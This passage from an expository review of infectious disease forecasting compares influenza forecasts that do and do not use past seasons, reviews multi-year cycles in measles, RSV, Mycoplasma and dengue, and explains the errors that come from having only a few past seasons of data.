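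Lu and Meyer (2020), in *Forecasting Flu Activity in the United States*, found the same narrowing over four seasons of national ILI, from 2014–15 to 2017–18. Their seasonal baseline used values from the same calendar week in earlier seasons. One week ahead, the best model gave the outcome about 2.6 times the probability density that the baseline did. The ratio fell to 1.8 at two weeks, 1.6 at three and 1.3 at four. Every model in the study had some seasonal component, so these ratios measure what recent data add to past seasons. Their decline is consistent with the time of year mattering more at longer horizons, but it would also occur if forecasts got worse further ahead.

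Model rankings changed from season to season. Reich, McGowan and colleagues (2019) compared 21 models over seven seasons in *Accuracy of real-time multi-model ensemble forecasts*. More than half beat the seasonal baseline one, two and three weeks ahead, but 10 models each had at least one season in which they were more accurate than the model with the best average. One season's results are therefore a poor basis for choosing between two ways of using past seasons.

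The same study combined the 21 models, weighting them by past accuracy, and submitted the combined forecasts in real time in 2017–18. That season's peak was among the highest on record, and in two regions ILI rose more than 20 percent above any earlier peak. The combination still beat all of its components and the seasonal baseline, but it scored lower than it had over the seven earlier seasons (0.337 compared with 0.406). All the models had been trained on smaller peaks, and four to six weeks before the 2017–18 peak, the combination gave only about a 5 percent probability to the height that followed.

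### Results against the flat baseline

The hospital seasons give a different picture, partly because the opponent is different.

| Season | Models that beat the flat baseline | FluSight ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | 6 of 23 | second, relative WIS 0.82 |
| 2022–23 | 12 of 18 | fifth, relative WIS 0.77 |
| 2023–24 | 19 of 28 | ahead of 27 of the 28 |
| 2025–26 | 12 of 39, counting only those that did so in every jurisdiction | seventh |

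The first two rows come from Mathis and colleagues, who count the ensemble and the baseline in their totals. The 2023–24 figures come from CDC's evaluation, and the latest figures come from CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026).

The increase from 6 models to 12 does not show that forecasters' skill doubled, because the flat baseline, which repeats the last value, was harder to beat in 2021–22. That season's evaluation covered late February to mid-July 2022, when a modest wave rose and fell slowly. The wave also came in spring, when forecasts based on past seasons would have predicted a decline. In 2022–23, admissions climbed steeply to 26,600 a week and fell almost as fast, and the flat baseline's average WIS was four times as high as the year before.

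The 2025–26 result may reflect real progress. Twelve models beat the baseline in every jurisdiction, while in 2022–23 no submitted model matched or beat it everywhere. Teams had three more winters of hospital data by 2025, but they had also had time to improve their forecasts in other ways.

A model can beat the flat baseline without using past seasons. One of the six models that beat it in 2021–22 was a random walk, which moves forward from the latest values and needs no seasonal information. Its relative WIS was 0.93.

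Europe's results have the same limitation. The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control launched RespiCast, a forecasting hub for 26 countries, in 2023. According to *Performance evaluation of RespiCast ensemble forecasts for primary care syndromic indicators* (2025), its ensemble forecasts of influenza-like illness and acute respiratory infections one to four weeks ahead beat a flat baseline in most countries and weeks during the 2023–24 and 2024–25 winters, although their intervals tended to be too narrow. Beating a flat baseline shows that the forecasts were useful, but not how much of their accuracy came from earlier winters.

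### The same model with and without past seasons

The 22 models that Reich, Brooks and colleagues compared include a matched pair of SARIMA models, only one of which uses seasonal differencing, meaning that it subtracts last year's value for the same week. On average across the ten regions, the country as a whole and all four horizons, the model without seasonal differencing gave a probability of 0.36 to values near the outcome, and the model with it gave 0.38. Differencing helped in nine of the eleven places, had no effect in one and hurt in one. The seasonal baseline scored 0.27, so most of the improvement over it came without differencing. However, the undifferenced model can still give weight to values from a year earlier, so this comparison may understate the value of past seasons.

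A second comparison tests the same model with and without the time of year. Kernel conditional density estimation (KCDE), which was among the best models in Lu and Meyer's study, forecasts from past weeks, giving more weight to those that most resemble the present one. Its seasonal version also gives more weight to weeks from the same time of year. KCDE's developers fitted both versions to 14 years of national ILI data and forecast the next three seasons. The seasonal component raised the average log score, the logarithm of the density given to the outcome, from −1.04 to −0.67, which is equivalent to a 45 percent higher density (e^0.37 ≈ 1.45). In the weeks of highest incidence, the density was 62 percent higher, which supports the idea that the date matters more near the peak.

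These gains are larger than a forecaster should expect at short range. The average includes horizons far beyond four weeks, where the time of year helps most. The developers also used final data, and the three seasons they tested contain few high weeks. In the same test on dengue in San Juan, Puerto Rico, where seasons vary more than influenza seasons do, the gain over all weeks was only 13 percent.

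The third comparison varies the length of the training record. Jafari, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Key Features of Time Series Foundation Models from Epidemic Forecasting*, trained the Temporal Fusion Transformer, a neural network, on either 3 or 20 years of regional ILI data. They tested both versions on the last six months of a series that ended in early 2025. The table gives the mean squared error at each horizon.

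| Horizon | 3 years of data | 20 years of data | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.077 | 0.099 | +29% |
| 2 weeks | 0.436 | 0.312 | −28% |
| 3 weeks | 0.783 | 0.554 | −29% |
| 4 weeks | 1.036 | 0.746 | −28% |

Measured by RMSE, the long record made the one-week forecast 13 percent worse and the two- to four-week forecasts about 15 percent better. The loss at one week fits the argument that the latest values are nearly sufficient for forecasting that far ahead. The invented case suggests that the gain should keep growing after the second week, but it doesn't.

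Some of the benefit of a twenty-year record may come from general training on time series rather than from information about influenza seasons. In another experiment, Jafari and colleagues first trained a different network, PatchTST, on California road traffic data. This left its one-week error almost unchanged and cut its four-week error by 5 percent, about as much as first training it on influenza hospitalizations did. The test also covers only one winter. The three-year record probably consisted mostly of the unusual seasons after the pandemic, so a longer one may have helped because it included more February peaks like that of 2025.

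Together, the three comparisons suggest that using data from past seasons reduces forecast errors by perhaps 10 to 20 percent at two to four weeks, and by little or nothing at one week. This estimate is rough because the studies use different scores and only one reports results separately for each horizon.

### Forecasts near the peak

Before an epidemic peaks, current data are little help in predicting how high it will go. Lu and Meyer scored forecasts of the peak's height and date made before the peak occurred. On both, their seasonal baseline did almost as well as the best model, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The baseline gave the correct height about five times the probability that a forecast treating every height as equally likely would have given it. Models that followed the calendar closely did best in the two ordinary seasons, 2014–15 and 2016–17, and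 KCDE did best on height in the two unusual ones.

Before the peak, only one of the 22 models in the larger comparison assigned an average probability above 30 percent to values near the true peak height. For peak timing, three models assigned more than 30 percent to dates within a week of the true peak when forecasting one week ahead of it, and 14 did so in the peak week.

Weekly forecasts are also at their worst around the peak. In one week of 2022–23, the FluSight ensemble's 95 percent intervals for four weeks ahead contained only 15 percent of outcomes. In 2023–24, coverage was lowest at the peak, in the week ending December 30. In 2025–26, the ensemble's 95 percent interval for national admissions missed the rise in late December and the fall in mid-January. Using the time of year may help forecasts more near the peak than at other points in the season, but it has not made them reliable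 near the peak.

### Anticipating the peak from the epidemic itself

Slowing growth, like the date, can warn of a peak. An epidemic slows as people become immune, so its growth rate usually falls for some weeks before admissions do. Suppose weekly admissions are 100, 150, 210, 273 and 328. Growth has dropped from 50 percent to 40, 30 and 20. If it keeps dropping by 10 percentage points a week, admissions will reach about 360 next week, stay there for a week and then fall. A model that assumes growth stays at 20 percent would forecast 472 in two weeks. In real data, noise and late reports can hide a slowdown or create a false one.

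Gibson, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Outbreak Forecasts Through Model Augmentation*, developed a way to add this behavior to any model, which they call epimodulation. If ŷ(*h*) is the original forecast *h* weeks ahead, the adjusted forecast is

ŷ(*h*) × exp(−θ × [ŷ(1) + … + ŷ(*h*)])

The exponential represents the loss of susceptible people, so the more infections a model predicts, the more the exponential reduces its later forecasts. With θ = 0.0005, forecasts of 100, 130, 169 and 220 become 95, 116, 138 and 161. The chosen θ is the one that would have given the smallest errors in earlier forecasts.

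Gibson and colleagues applied it to three simple models of influenza admissions from January 2022 to May 2023. The table gives the reduction in average absolute error.

| Model | 1 week | 4 weeks | All horizons | November 2022–February 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 7.7% | 20.9% | 17.6% | 23.9% |
| Holt-Winters (level and trend smoothing) | 9.6% | 21.2% | 17.7% | 24.4% |
| Spline (smooth curve) | 16.0% | 26.5% | 23.2% | 28.2% |

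The gains grow from one week ahead to four and are largest around the peak, as seasonal information should make them. A model that better represents how epidemics slow could show the same pattern, so the pattern alone cannot identify the source of the gains. The 2022–23 peak came in early December, when the calendar would have been a poor guide. The method also reduced errors for COVID-19 by 8 to 12.5 percent between 2020 and 2023, a period with six waves and no settled season.

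Epimodulation provides limited evidence about immunity. Its multiplier is never above 1, so it can only lower forecasts. That would help any model that tends to overshoot, so some of the gain might come from damping alone. The method also depends on past epidemics, though not on their dates. In a simulated outbreak, θ stayed at zero until the first wave began to slow, and the model predicted the second peak better because it had data from the first. Estimating θ from a mild season could make forecasts too low in a severe one.

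Older results also suggest that a model can do without detailed seasonal patterns if it represents transmission well. Reich, Brooks and colleagues compared the three best statistical models, all of which relied on past seasons, with the three best transmission models. The two groups' average scores were within 0.02 of each other two to four weeks ahead. Transmission models can also use seasonal information such as humidity, as several teams did in 2015–16. None of the models in the influenza test of epimodulation used the time of year as an input, so it is unknown how much of the gain would remain in a model that already used past seasons.

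## Cycles longer than a year

The seasonal inputs described so far repeat every 52 weeks, but some diseases also have cycles of two years or more, because a large epidemic leaves too few susceptible people for another until births or fading immunity add more. Lags of two or more years can capture such a cycle if it is regular and the record is long enough to show it. Measles met both conditions in some cities before vaccination. The evidence for dengue and influenza is much weaker.

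### How one epidemic delays the next

Measles leaves lifelong immunity, so before vaccination nearly all new susceptible people were newborns. Dalziel, Bjørnstad and colleagues (2016), in *Persistent Chaos of Measles Epidemics in the Prevaccination United States*, kept count of them in steps of two weeks, roughly the time from one infection to the next:

susceptible at the next step = susceptible now + births − new cases

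The number of new cases depends on how many people are infected, how many are susceptible, and a transmission rate that changes with the time of year, probably because of school holidays.

Suppose a city of one million has 20,000 births a year, and measles can cause a large epidemic only when well over 50,000 people are susceptible.

| Winter | Susceptible before | Cases | Susceptible after | After a year of births |
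|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 65,000 | 35,000 | 30,000 | 50,000 |
| Second | 50,000 | 5,000 | 45,000 | 65,000 |
| Third | 65,000 | 35,000 | 30,000 | 50,000 |

The city has a large epidemic every second winter, and the 40,000 cases in each cycle equal two years of births. With 32,000 births a year, the number of susceptible people would climb back to 62,000 in one year, and large epidemics would come almost every winter. With 12,000 births, it would take three years to reach 66,000. Vaccinating 40 percent of newborns would have the same effect as cutting births from 20,000 to 12,000. *Seasonality and the persistence and invasion of measles* uses this equivalence to explain why epidemics became less frequent during vaccination campaigns.

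Births roughly determine the time between epidemics, and the school year makes it a whole number of years. If the susceptible population were replenished 19 months after a January epidemic, that would be in August, when schools are closed. The next epidemic would not start until children were back in class, and would peak about two years after the last.

### Measles in British and American cities

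Real epidemics followed this pattern in England and Wales. Dalziel and colleagues fitted their model to 40 cities there from 1944 to 1964, and to 40 US cities from 1920 to 1940. Most of the British cities had a large epidemic every second year. A simulation of London that used no case counts after the start stayed close to the real epidemics for 20 years.

The cycle could still change length. *Long-term dynamics of measles in London*, which covers 1897 to 1991, found a two-year cycle in 65 percent of weeks. Epidemics switched from yearly to two-yearly around 1920, back to yearly in the early 1940s, and to two-yearly again in 1950. A lag of 104 weeks suits both patterns, since a yearly epidemic also repeats every two years, but it would have misled forecasters for about two years after a switch. In China, where birth rates were high, epidemics came almost every year from 1951 to 1965, according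 to *Characteristics of measles epidemics in China (1951-2004) and implications for elimination*.

American cities had larger and less regular epidemics, which came about three years apart on average in Los Angeles. Dalziel and colleagues traced the difference to a slightly longer summer period of low transmission. In most of the US cities, the model was chaotic, meaning that two simulations starting with almost the same number of susceptible people drifted apart until their epidemics fell in different years. Nobody can measure the number of susceptible people precisely enough to forecast epidemics in such a city many years ahead. A forecast for next month is much less affected because the error has little time to grow.

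### RSV and *Mycoplasma pneumoniae*

In parts of Central Europe, a large early season of RSV alternates with a small late one. *The biennial cycle of respiratory syncytial virus outbreaks in Croatia* (Mlinaric-Galinovic, Welliver and colleagues, 2008) reports that the pattern repeated every 23 to 25 months, based on tests of 3,435 children in Zagreb hospitals over 11 winters. *Defining the timing of respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) outbreaks* (Terletskaia-Ladwig, Enders and colleagues, 2005) reports the same alternation around Stuttgart from 1996 to 2004.

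In Zagreb, a forecast using a 52-week lag would get both the size and the timing of the epidemic wrong. The small epidemic of 2006 peaked in March or April, and the larger one that followed peaked in December or January. A 104-week lag would match large seasons with large ones.

The cause of the alternation is unclear. *Does the viral subtype influence the biennial cycle of respiratory syncytial virus?* ruled out a change in the dominant subtype, because subtype B caused about four-fifths of cases in both the small and the large epidemic. According to the same study, RSV follows a different pattern in Great Britain and the Americas, so the two-year lag does not apply to US data.

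COVID-19 interrupted the RSV cycle. According to *Assessing the Impact of Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, nine European countries, including Germany, detected almost no RSV in 2020–21, and the Netherlands had two epidemics the following season. After a break like that, forecasters can no longer tell whether the next season will be large or small by counting years from the last large one.

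Epidemics of *Mycoplasma pneumoniae*, a bacterium that causes pneumonia mostly in children and young adults, recurred about every four years in England and Wales, and every three to five years in Denmark between 1946 and 1995, according to *Mycoplasma pneumoniae Epidemiology in England and Wales*. Waning immunity is a plausible cause, but Omori, Nakata and colleagues (2015), in *The determinant of periodicity in Mycoplasma pneumoniae incidence*, found that it produces a cycle only if immunity lasts about equally long in everyone. If everyone infected in one epidemic loses immunity after about four years, they become susceptible together and can feed the next epidemic. If immunity lasts four years on average but people lose it at a constant rate, 22 percent are susceptible again within a year and 37 percent are still immune after four, so there is no sudden supply of susceptible people.

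Japan's record shows that such a cycle can stop being a reliable predictor. Mycoplasma epidemics there came every four years from 1960 to 1988, in the same years as the Olympic Games, and people called the disease "Olympic pneumonia". According to *Macrolide-Resistant Mycoplasma pneumoniae Among Japanese Children from 2008 to 2024*, the pattern disappeared after new antibiotics came into use. Epidemics occurred again in 2011 and 2016, but the next did not come until 2024. Eight regular epidemics would have persuaded most forecasters to rely on the four-year cycle, but forecasts based on it would have been wrong in the 1990s and again in 2020.

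### Detecting a cycle

The simplest test for a cycle is autocorrelation, the correlation of a series with its own earlier values. Suppose a disease causes 10, 2, 9, 3, 11, 1, 8 and 4 thousand cases in eight successive years. The autocorrelation is −0.84 at a lag of one year and 0.69 at two years, as expected when large and small years alternate. With only eight values, though, chance alone typically produces correlations of about 0.35 in either direction.

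A spectrum shows how much of the variation in a series comes from cycles of each length, so a two-year cycle appears as a peak at two years. The more regular the cycle, the sharper the peak. In a rubella model in *Characterizing the dynamics of rubella relative to measles*, the spectrum has a sharp peak at one year and a broad one around five or six. The broad peak arises because chance fluctuations set off larger epidemics at irregular intervals of about five or six years.

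Spectra can also suggest cycles that do not exist. Epidemic data change slowly, since this month's infections come from last month's, and any slowly changing series drifts up and down over several years. If 90 percent of each month's departure from the average carries over to the next month, with random noise added, the spectrum is about ten times as high at a period of four years as at one year, even though the series contains no cycle. A fair test should therefore compare the height of a peak with what drift alone would produce.

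Wavelet analysis fits short waves at each point in the series, so it can show when a cycle starts, stops or changes length. It is unreliable near the ends of the series, where part of the wave has no data to fit.

None of these methods can make up for too few repeats of a cycle. The table lists the number of complete cycles in records of different lengths.

| Record | Two-year cycle | Four-year cycle |
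|---|---|---|
| Three seasons | 1 | 0 |
| NHSN admissions, 2022–23 to 2025–26 | 2 | 1 |
| RSV in Zagreb, 11 winters | 5 | 2 |
| 20 seasons | 10 | 5 |
| *Mycoplasma* in Denmark, 50 years | 25 | 12 |

One cycle cannot show that a pattern repeats. Even five cycles give only a rough estimate of its length, because the spectrum of a 20-year record has values at periods of four and five years but none in between.

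### Dengue and El Niño

Dengue is seasonal in most places where it is established, and a major epidemic comes every few years. Four related viruses, called serotypes, cause it. Infection with one serotype gives lasting immunity to it but only temporary protection against the others. A large epidemic may therefore suppress dengue for a few years, until a serotype that few people have had starts the next one. Another proposed cause of these multiyear cycles is El Niño, the irregular warming of the tropical Pacific, which changes temperature and rainfall and so affects the mosquitoes that spread dengue.

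Cazelles, Chavez et al. (2005), in *Nonstationary Influence of El Niño on the Synchronous Dengue Epidemics in Thailand*, argued that El Niño affects dengue epidemics in Thailand in some periods and not in others. Their wavelet test compared the data with a purely random series, and slow drift can appear significant in that test. Johansson, Cummings and Glass (2009), in *Multiyear Climate Variability and Dengue*, used a stricter comparison on 14 to 22 years of monthly cases from Puerto Rico, Mexico and Thailand. The yearly cycle was clear in all three places, but no longer cycle was statistically significant. In Puerto Rico, the signal at three to six years came mainly from two epidemics, in 1994 and 1998.

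Johansson and colleagues found that dengue in Puerto Rico moved with El Niño between 1995 and 2002. The match lasted 68 months at a period of about 3.6 years, which random series would equal or exceed only 1.6 percent of the time. But 68 months covers only about one and a half cycles, and the researchers thought the match might reflect a single outbreak that coincided with an El Niño. The proposed link through local weather also failed a check, because El Niño was associated with temperature but not rainfall in Puerto Rico, while dengue was associated with rainfall but not temperature.

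Results from Vietnam are mixed as well. *Dengue Dynamics in Binh Thuan Province, Southern Vietnam* reports a significant two- to three-year cycle, but only from 1996 to 2001, long enough for two or three cycles. *Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Dengue Epidemics, Southern Vietnam* found no multi-year cycle in the region as a whole from 2001 to 2010, but in three provinces a multi-year cycle was at least as strong as the yearly one. Immunity probably affects the spacing of dengue epidemics, but the records are too short to establish a period that a forecaster could use.

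### What multi-year lags add to dengue forecasts

Longer lags can improve a forecast even without a proven cycle. *Evaluating the performance of infectious disease forecasts* (Johansson, Reich and colleagues, 2016) compared 39 models for forecasting monthly dengue cases in Mexico one to six months ahead from 1990 to 2007. A model that used only last month's cases did well one month ahead, but at two months it was less accurate than the historical average for the calendar month. Adding a one-year lag improved the forecasts at every horizon. The best models for one to three months ahead also used year-to-year changes, at lags of up to three years. For four to six months ahead, one such lag was enough. Weather data added little once a model had the seasonal lags.

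The fitted weights on past yearly changes were negative in every state and smaller for older years, so a sharp rise one year led the model to forecast a fall the next. Johansson and colleagues attribute this to immunity after large outbreaks. Simple averaging would produce the same pattern. Let *y*₁, *y*₂ and *y*₃ be the logarithm of cases in the same month one, two and three years ago. If the weights on the two yearly changes are −2/3 and −1/3, the forecast is

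*y*₁ − ⅔(*y*₁ − *y*₂) − ⅓(*y*₂ − *y*₃) = (*y*₁ + *y*₂ + *y*₃) / 3

which is the average of the last three years. A disease whose seasons varied at random around a fixed level would give these weights without any immunity. The longer lags may therefore help because they give a steadier estimate of a normal season. Evidence for a cycle would be a forecast below the average after a large epidemic.

The improvement also has limits. When Johansson and colleagues tested two selected models on data from 2008 to 2012, forecasts made three months ahead often missed large epidemics. Their range for the peak season typically ran from almost no cases to more than Mexico had ever reported.

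Open challenges have produced similar results. US government agencies launched the Dengue Forecasting Project in 2015, and 16 teams forecast the peak week, peak height and total size of eight past seasons in San Juan, Puerto Rico, and Iquitos, Peru. *An open challenge to advance probabilistic forecasting for dengue epidemics* (Johansson, Apfeldorf and colleagues, 2019) reports that many early-season forecasts did worse than giving every outcome the same probability. A simple baseline with seasonal lags of three years in Iquitos and four in San Juan made the best forecasts of the peak week and had the most reliable probabilities overall. Models that used climate data gave the actual outcome about 13 percent less probability than models that did not. Only two teams used the serotype data, so the challenge could not test the most plausible cause of a multi-year cycle.

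In *A statistical model for forecasting probabilistic epidemic bands for dengue cases*, Freitas, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) forecast a whole year of dengue in 118 Brazilian health districts from past seasons alone. For 2023–24, the model used eight seasons of data, and the 90th percentile of its forecast was 2.22 million cases. Brazil recorded 6.45 million, more than three times its previous largest epidemic. Freitas and colleagues attribute this partly to the spread of dengue into new areas, where few people were immune, and partly to El Niño.

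The model treats each season's size as independent of the last, so adding the record season raised its median forecast for 2024–25 from 1.07 million to 1.53 million. The susceptible balance would suggest lowering the forecast wherever the same serotypes kept circulating, because many people there had just become immune. Serotype and immunity data could help a forecaster decide whether to raise or lower it, but Freitas and colleagues say these data are often very limited.

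Results from Brazil's dengue forecasting challenges favor combining models. *Leveraging probabilistic forecasts for dengue preparedness and control* describes the 2024 challenge, in which six teams took part and no model was consistently best. In 2025, 15 teams submitted 19 models. *Infodengue-Mosqlimate Challenge 2025* (Coelho, 2025) reports that a combination of the five models that did best in earlier tests was on average 12 percent more accurate than the best single model. Neither challenge measured how much multi-year lags contribute.

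### Do influenza subtypes take turns?

The dominant influenza A subtype often switches between A(H1N1) and A(H3N2) from one season to the next. If infection with one gives some protection against the other, a season dominated by A(H1N1) could leave fewer people susceptible to A(H3N2).

*Cross-reactive immunity potentially drives global oscillation and opposed alternation patterns* used the genetic sequences of about 2,100 viruses to estimate how fast each subtype spread. A(H1N1) spread faster from 2009 to 2011 and A(H3N2) from 2011 to 2013. This period includes only one reversal, so it does not show a repeating cycle, and it began with a pandemic, when A(H1N1) had an advantage because it was new.

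A longer record supports cross-protection between influenza subtypes better than it supports a regular cycle. *Dynamic interactions of influenza viruses in Hong Kong during 1998-2018* estimated that infection with A(H1N1) gives about 40 percent as much protection against A(H3N2) as against A(H1N1). Protection in the other direction was weak, and some antibody surveys have found little or none in either direction. Protection that works mainly one way need not make the subtypes alternate regularly, and new variants arrive at irregular intervals. The change in the US from A(H3N2) last winter to A(H1N1) this autumn is consistent with alternation, but it is a single switch. A forecaster probably gains more from knowing which subtype is circulating, and which circulated recently, than from a two-year lag.

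### Sunspots and influenza pandemics

The number of sunspots rises and falls over about 11 years, and several researchers have claimed that influenza pandemics follow this cycle. Towers (2017), in *Sunspot activity and influenza pandemics*, traced the claim to a 1978 letter in *Nature* by Hope-Simpson, who listed six pandemics between 1918 and 1971, all within a year of a sunspot maximum. Researchers generally recognize only three in that period, in 1918, 1957 and 1968. All three fell within a year of a maximum, but so did 16 of the 54 years from 1918 to 1971, or 30 percent. Three out of three is consistent with any true rate from 29 to 100 percent, a range that just includes 30 percent. The probability that all three would do so by chance is under 3 percent, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because Hope-Simpson already knew the dates when he proposed the link.

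Later studies used longer lists of pandemics and reported significant results. Towers found copying errors in all of these studies. Ertel (1994) claimed that pandemics cluster around sunspot maxima and minima, and counted 36 percent of years as close to one or the other. The correct figure was 54 percent. Ertel also treated lists that had copied from one another as independent sources. Yeung (2006) defined high sunspot activity as above the 60th percentile, but the result disappeared with slightly different cutoffs.

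Towers then repeated the analyses with ten published lists of pandemics, two ways of counting sunspots and several statistical tests, and none of them showed a significant association. There were too few pandemics to rule out a weak effect, but the earlier evidence for one did not hold up when reanalyzed.

A few events can fit many different cycles. The pandemics of 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009 all fall within a year of a peak in a 10-year cycle (1918, 1958, 1968 and 2008) and in a 13-year cycle (1917, 1956, 1969 and 2008). If four pandemics occurred at random dates, a search through every whole-year period from 8 to 15 years would find an average of 0.4 cycles that fit this closely, and allowing fractional periods would add more. Both cycles fit the past pandemics to within a year, but the 10-year cycle next peaks in 2028 and the 13-year cycle in 2034.

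## Errors that come from having few past seasons

Four years of weekly NHSN admissions for the 50 states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico contain more than 10,000 values but cover only four winters. They therefore provide about four pieces of evidence on how high admissions can climb, or whether they usually decline in January. Forecasters make errors when they judge the amount of evidence by the number of weeks rather than the number of winters.

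### How much evidence a short record holds

Weeks of the same season resemble one another because they share its causes. If few people are immune to the dominant virus, admissions run high from December to February, and in most states. Statisticians express the resulting loss of information as an effective sample size, the number of independent values that would be equally informative. For *K* seasons with *m* values each, it is

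effective sample size = *Km* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*r*]

where *r* is the correlation between two values from the same season. Suppose *r* is 0.5 for the level of admissions. The 14 values that Delphi used for each state's climatological forecast in 2024–25 came from two seasons, so they were worth 3.5 independent ones. Pooling all the states gave about 700 values, which were worth 4.0. No amount of further data from the same two winters could raise the figure above *K*/*r*, which is 4.

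The formula is a simplification, because it treats any two weeks of a season as equally alike, but it shows why a short record harms some parts of a model more than others. Week-to-week changes are much less correlated within a season than levels are. If *r* were 0.02 for these changes, the same 700 values would be worth 88 independent ones. Two winters can therefore be enough to estimate how closely one week follows another, but not what a normal January looks like.

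### The chance of a record

A short record also understates how much seasons can differ. Suppose that seasons are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have occurred is equally likely. Take *n* past seasons and the next one, which makes *n* + 1. Each of them is equally likely to have the highest peak, so the next season has a chance of 1/(*n* + 1) of setting a record high. It has the same chance of setting a record low. Because it cannot do both once there is a past season to compare it with, the chance of one or the other is

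2 / (*n* + 1)

| Past seasons | Chance of a record high or low | Chance of a record high |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 33% |
| 4 | 40% | 20% |
| 10 | 18% | 9% |
| 20 | 10% | 5% |
| 39 | 5% | 2.5% |

The chance that a new season falls outside the range of past ones does not depend on how peak heights are distributed, and it is the same for the peak week or the length of the season. In 2024–25, when the hospital data covered two ordinary seasons, the new season peaked higher and later than both. This was not especially unlikely, since peak height and peak timing each had a 67 percent chance of falling outside the earlier range. With four past seasons and three features that varied independently, the chance of at least one falling outside the range would be 78 percent.

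A forecaster needs 39 seasons for the range from the lowest to the highest past peak to serve as a 95 percent interval. Even the ILI series has only 29, including the pandemic years. FluSight also asks for the 1 and 99 percent quantiles, which require 99 seasons by the same reasoning.

With four past seasons of data, about 21 of the 52 places that FluSight covers should, in an average year, have a peak higher or lower than in any of those seasons. These extremes are not independent, because the same winter affects every place, so the actual number will be far higher in some years and close to zero in others.

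Real seasons are only roughly exchangeable. Growth in testing makes record highs more likely, and immunity left by a large epidemic makes another one less likely the following year. Information about the current season also changes the odds. The formula works best as a check on preseason forecasts that give very little probability to values outside the range of a few past seasons.

### Matches that arise by chance

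With few past seasons, many unrelated series will appear to predict influenza. Five seasons can be ranked by size in 120 ways, so an unrelated series has a 1 in 120 chance of ranking them correctly. If all 50 million search terms that Google's engineers screened had been unrelated to influenza, about 417,000 would have ranked five seasons correctly by chance, and about 14 would have ranked ten seasons correctly.

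A search term can easily match influenza activity just because people search for it more in winter. The supplement to *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO* lists the 100 terms that best matched influenza-like illness from January 2004 to March 2009. Eighteen of them are unrelated to illness, including "basketball standings", "aloha ski", "virginia wrestling" and "las vegas shows march".

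A second list of search terms, chosen using data to May 2010, contains only terms related to health. The 14 months of added data included the 2009 pandemic, when influenza spread in spring and early autumn and few people were looking up basketball standings. The pandemic's unusual timing exposed false matches between search terms and influenza that five winters of data had not.

Google's engineers removed searches about high school basketball by hand from the first version of Google Flu Trends, but the model still had a less obvious weakness. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011) found that 48 percent of its search volume concerned complications of influenza, such as pneumonia, or symptoms of those complications. These searches had followed ILI closely through five ordinary seasons.

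In 2009, people searched for influenza complications less often than the level of influenza-like illness would have suggested. The correlation between the model's estimates and CDC's figures fell from 0.91 before the pandemic to 0.29 in the first wave (late March to early August), even though the researchers excluded two weeks of intense media attention. Over the whole pandemic, the estimates averaged 1.4 percentage points too low.

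Google then retrained the model with data that included the first wave, and the correlation for that wave rose to 0.95. This does not measure forecasting skill, because the training data included that wave's outcome. The second wave is a better test, since most of it came after the training data ended. The typical error for that wave fell from 2.3 points to 0.7.

Training on one abnormal epidemic prepared the model for a similar one, but not for winters such as 2012–13, when search habits changed for other reasons.

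### Seasons unlike those on record

COVID-19 has a shorter usable history than influenza and a weaker seasonal pattern. For its 2024–25 forecasts, Delphi had data from two past seasons, and its first submission was a plain average of climatology and the recent trend. The 2024–25 wave started later than the previous two, and states such as California, Florida and Texas had little or no winter wave. Shemetov and Weber attribute this partly to a wave in late summer.

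Suppose a state has a steady 100 admissions a week, and past seasons suggest 500 for the target week. The plain average forecasts 300. The weighted mix that Delphi adopted a week later gives climatology at most 9 percent of the weight at the median, so it forecasts no more than 136. Its upper quantiles would still allow for a wave.

Delphi's bad start counted against it all season, and its submitted COVID-19 forecasts had an average WIS of 44.8, compared with 35.2 for the combined forecast of all teams. Late revisions to the data also hurt the first forecasts, but by less, since other teams had the same data. The two purely climatological models had about 4.6 times the best model's error for COVID-19 and about twice its error for influenza. The climatological model that pooled all states did worst in small states.

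A season can also depart from the usual pattern after its peak. In the 2023–24 season, many northern states peaked near Christmas and again in late February or early March. Forecasts made at the start of February for New York, Pennsylvania and Michigan missed the second peak. Ray and colleagues report that both Flusion and the FluSight ensemble typically predicted that admissions would keep falling.

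The short hospital record is only part of the explanation, because Flusion was also trained on older ILI+ and FluSurv-NET seasons, many of which had second waves. Those waves came at different dates and were usually smaller than the first, so in most past seasons, flu kept declining in states that were past their peak in early February. More seasons might not have changed the median forecast, but they could have justified raising the upper end of its range.

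### Ten years of peak forecasts in Sweden

Spreco, Eriksson and colleagues (2020), in *Nowcasting (Short-Term Forecasting) of Influenza Epidemics in Local Settings, Sweden, 2008–2019*, followed one method through a pandemic and nine ordinary seasons in three counties. The method tracks calls about fever to a nurse advice line. In 2007–08 and 2008–09, changes in these calls came about 14 days before changes in influenza diagnoses, so the method waits until calls have peaked and predicts that diagnoses will peak 14 days after the calls did.

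The table shows how many days after the predicted date the actual peak came. Negative numbers mean that it came earlier.

| Season | Stockholm | West Gothia | Scania |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 pandemic | 56 | 56 | 42 |
| 2010–11 | 28 | 14 | 22 |
| 2011–12 to 2015–16 | −8 to 6 | −8 to 7 | −8 to 7 |
| 2016–17 | −7 | 7 | 14 |
| 2017–18 | −7 | 0 | 14 |
| 2018–19 | 0 | 7 | −7 |

In 2009 the method placed the peak six to eight weeks too early. It also predicted 2.2 diagnoses a day per 100,000 people at the peak in West Gothia, where the actual figure was 13.7. Spreco and colleagues think Sweden's mass vaccination campaign probably affected these forecasts.

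From 2011–12 onward, 19 of the 24 peak dates were within a week of the prediction. The researchers kept the 14-day gap and the choice of fever calls throughout, so this improvement did not come from a longer record. Two winters happened to be a good guide to most later seasons, but not to the pandemic or the season after it. The results for Stockholm and West Gothia are not independent, because Stockholm had no call data and the method used West Gothia's. The researchers suggest that Scania's two late misses may have occurred because commuting to Copenhagen exposed the county to a different epidemic.

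The same study shows how unstable an estimate from one season can be. Its method declares the start of an epidemic when daily diagnoses pass a threshold. In West Gothia, the threshold was 0.73 per 100,000 people when estimated from the 2008–09 season alone, and adding 2010–11 lowered it to 0.43. The alert came 12 days late in 2010–11 with the old threshold and a day early the next season with the new one.

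### Experts with the same short memory

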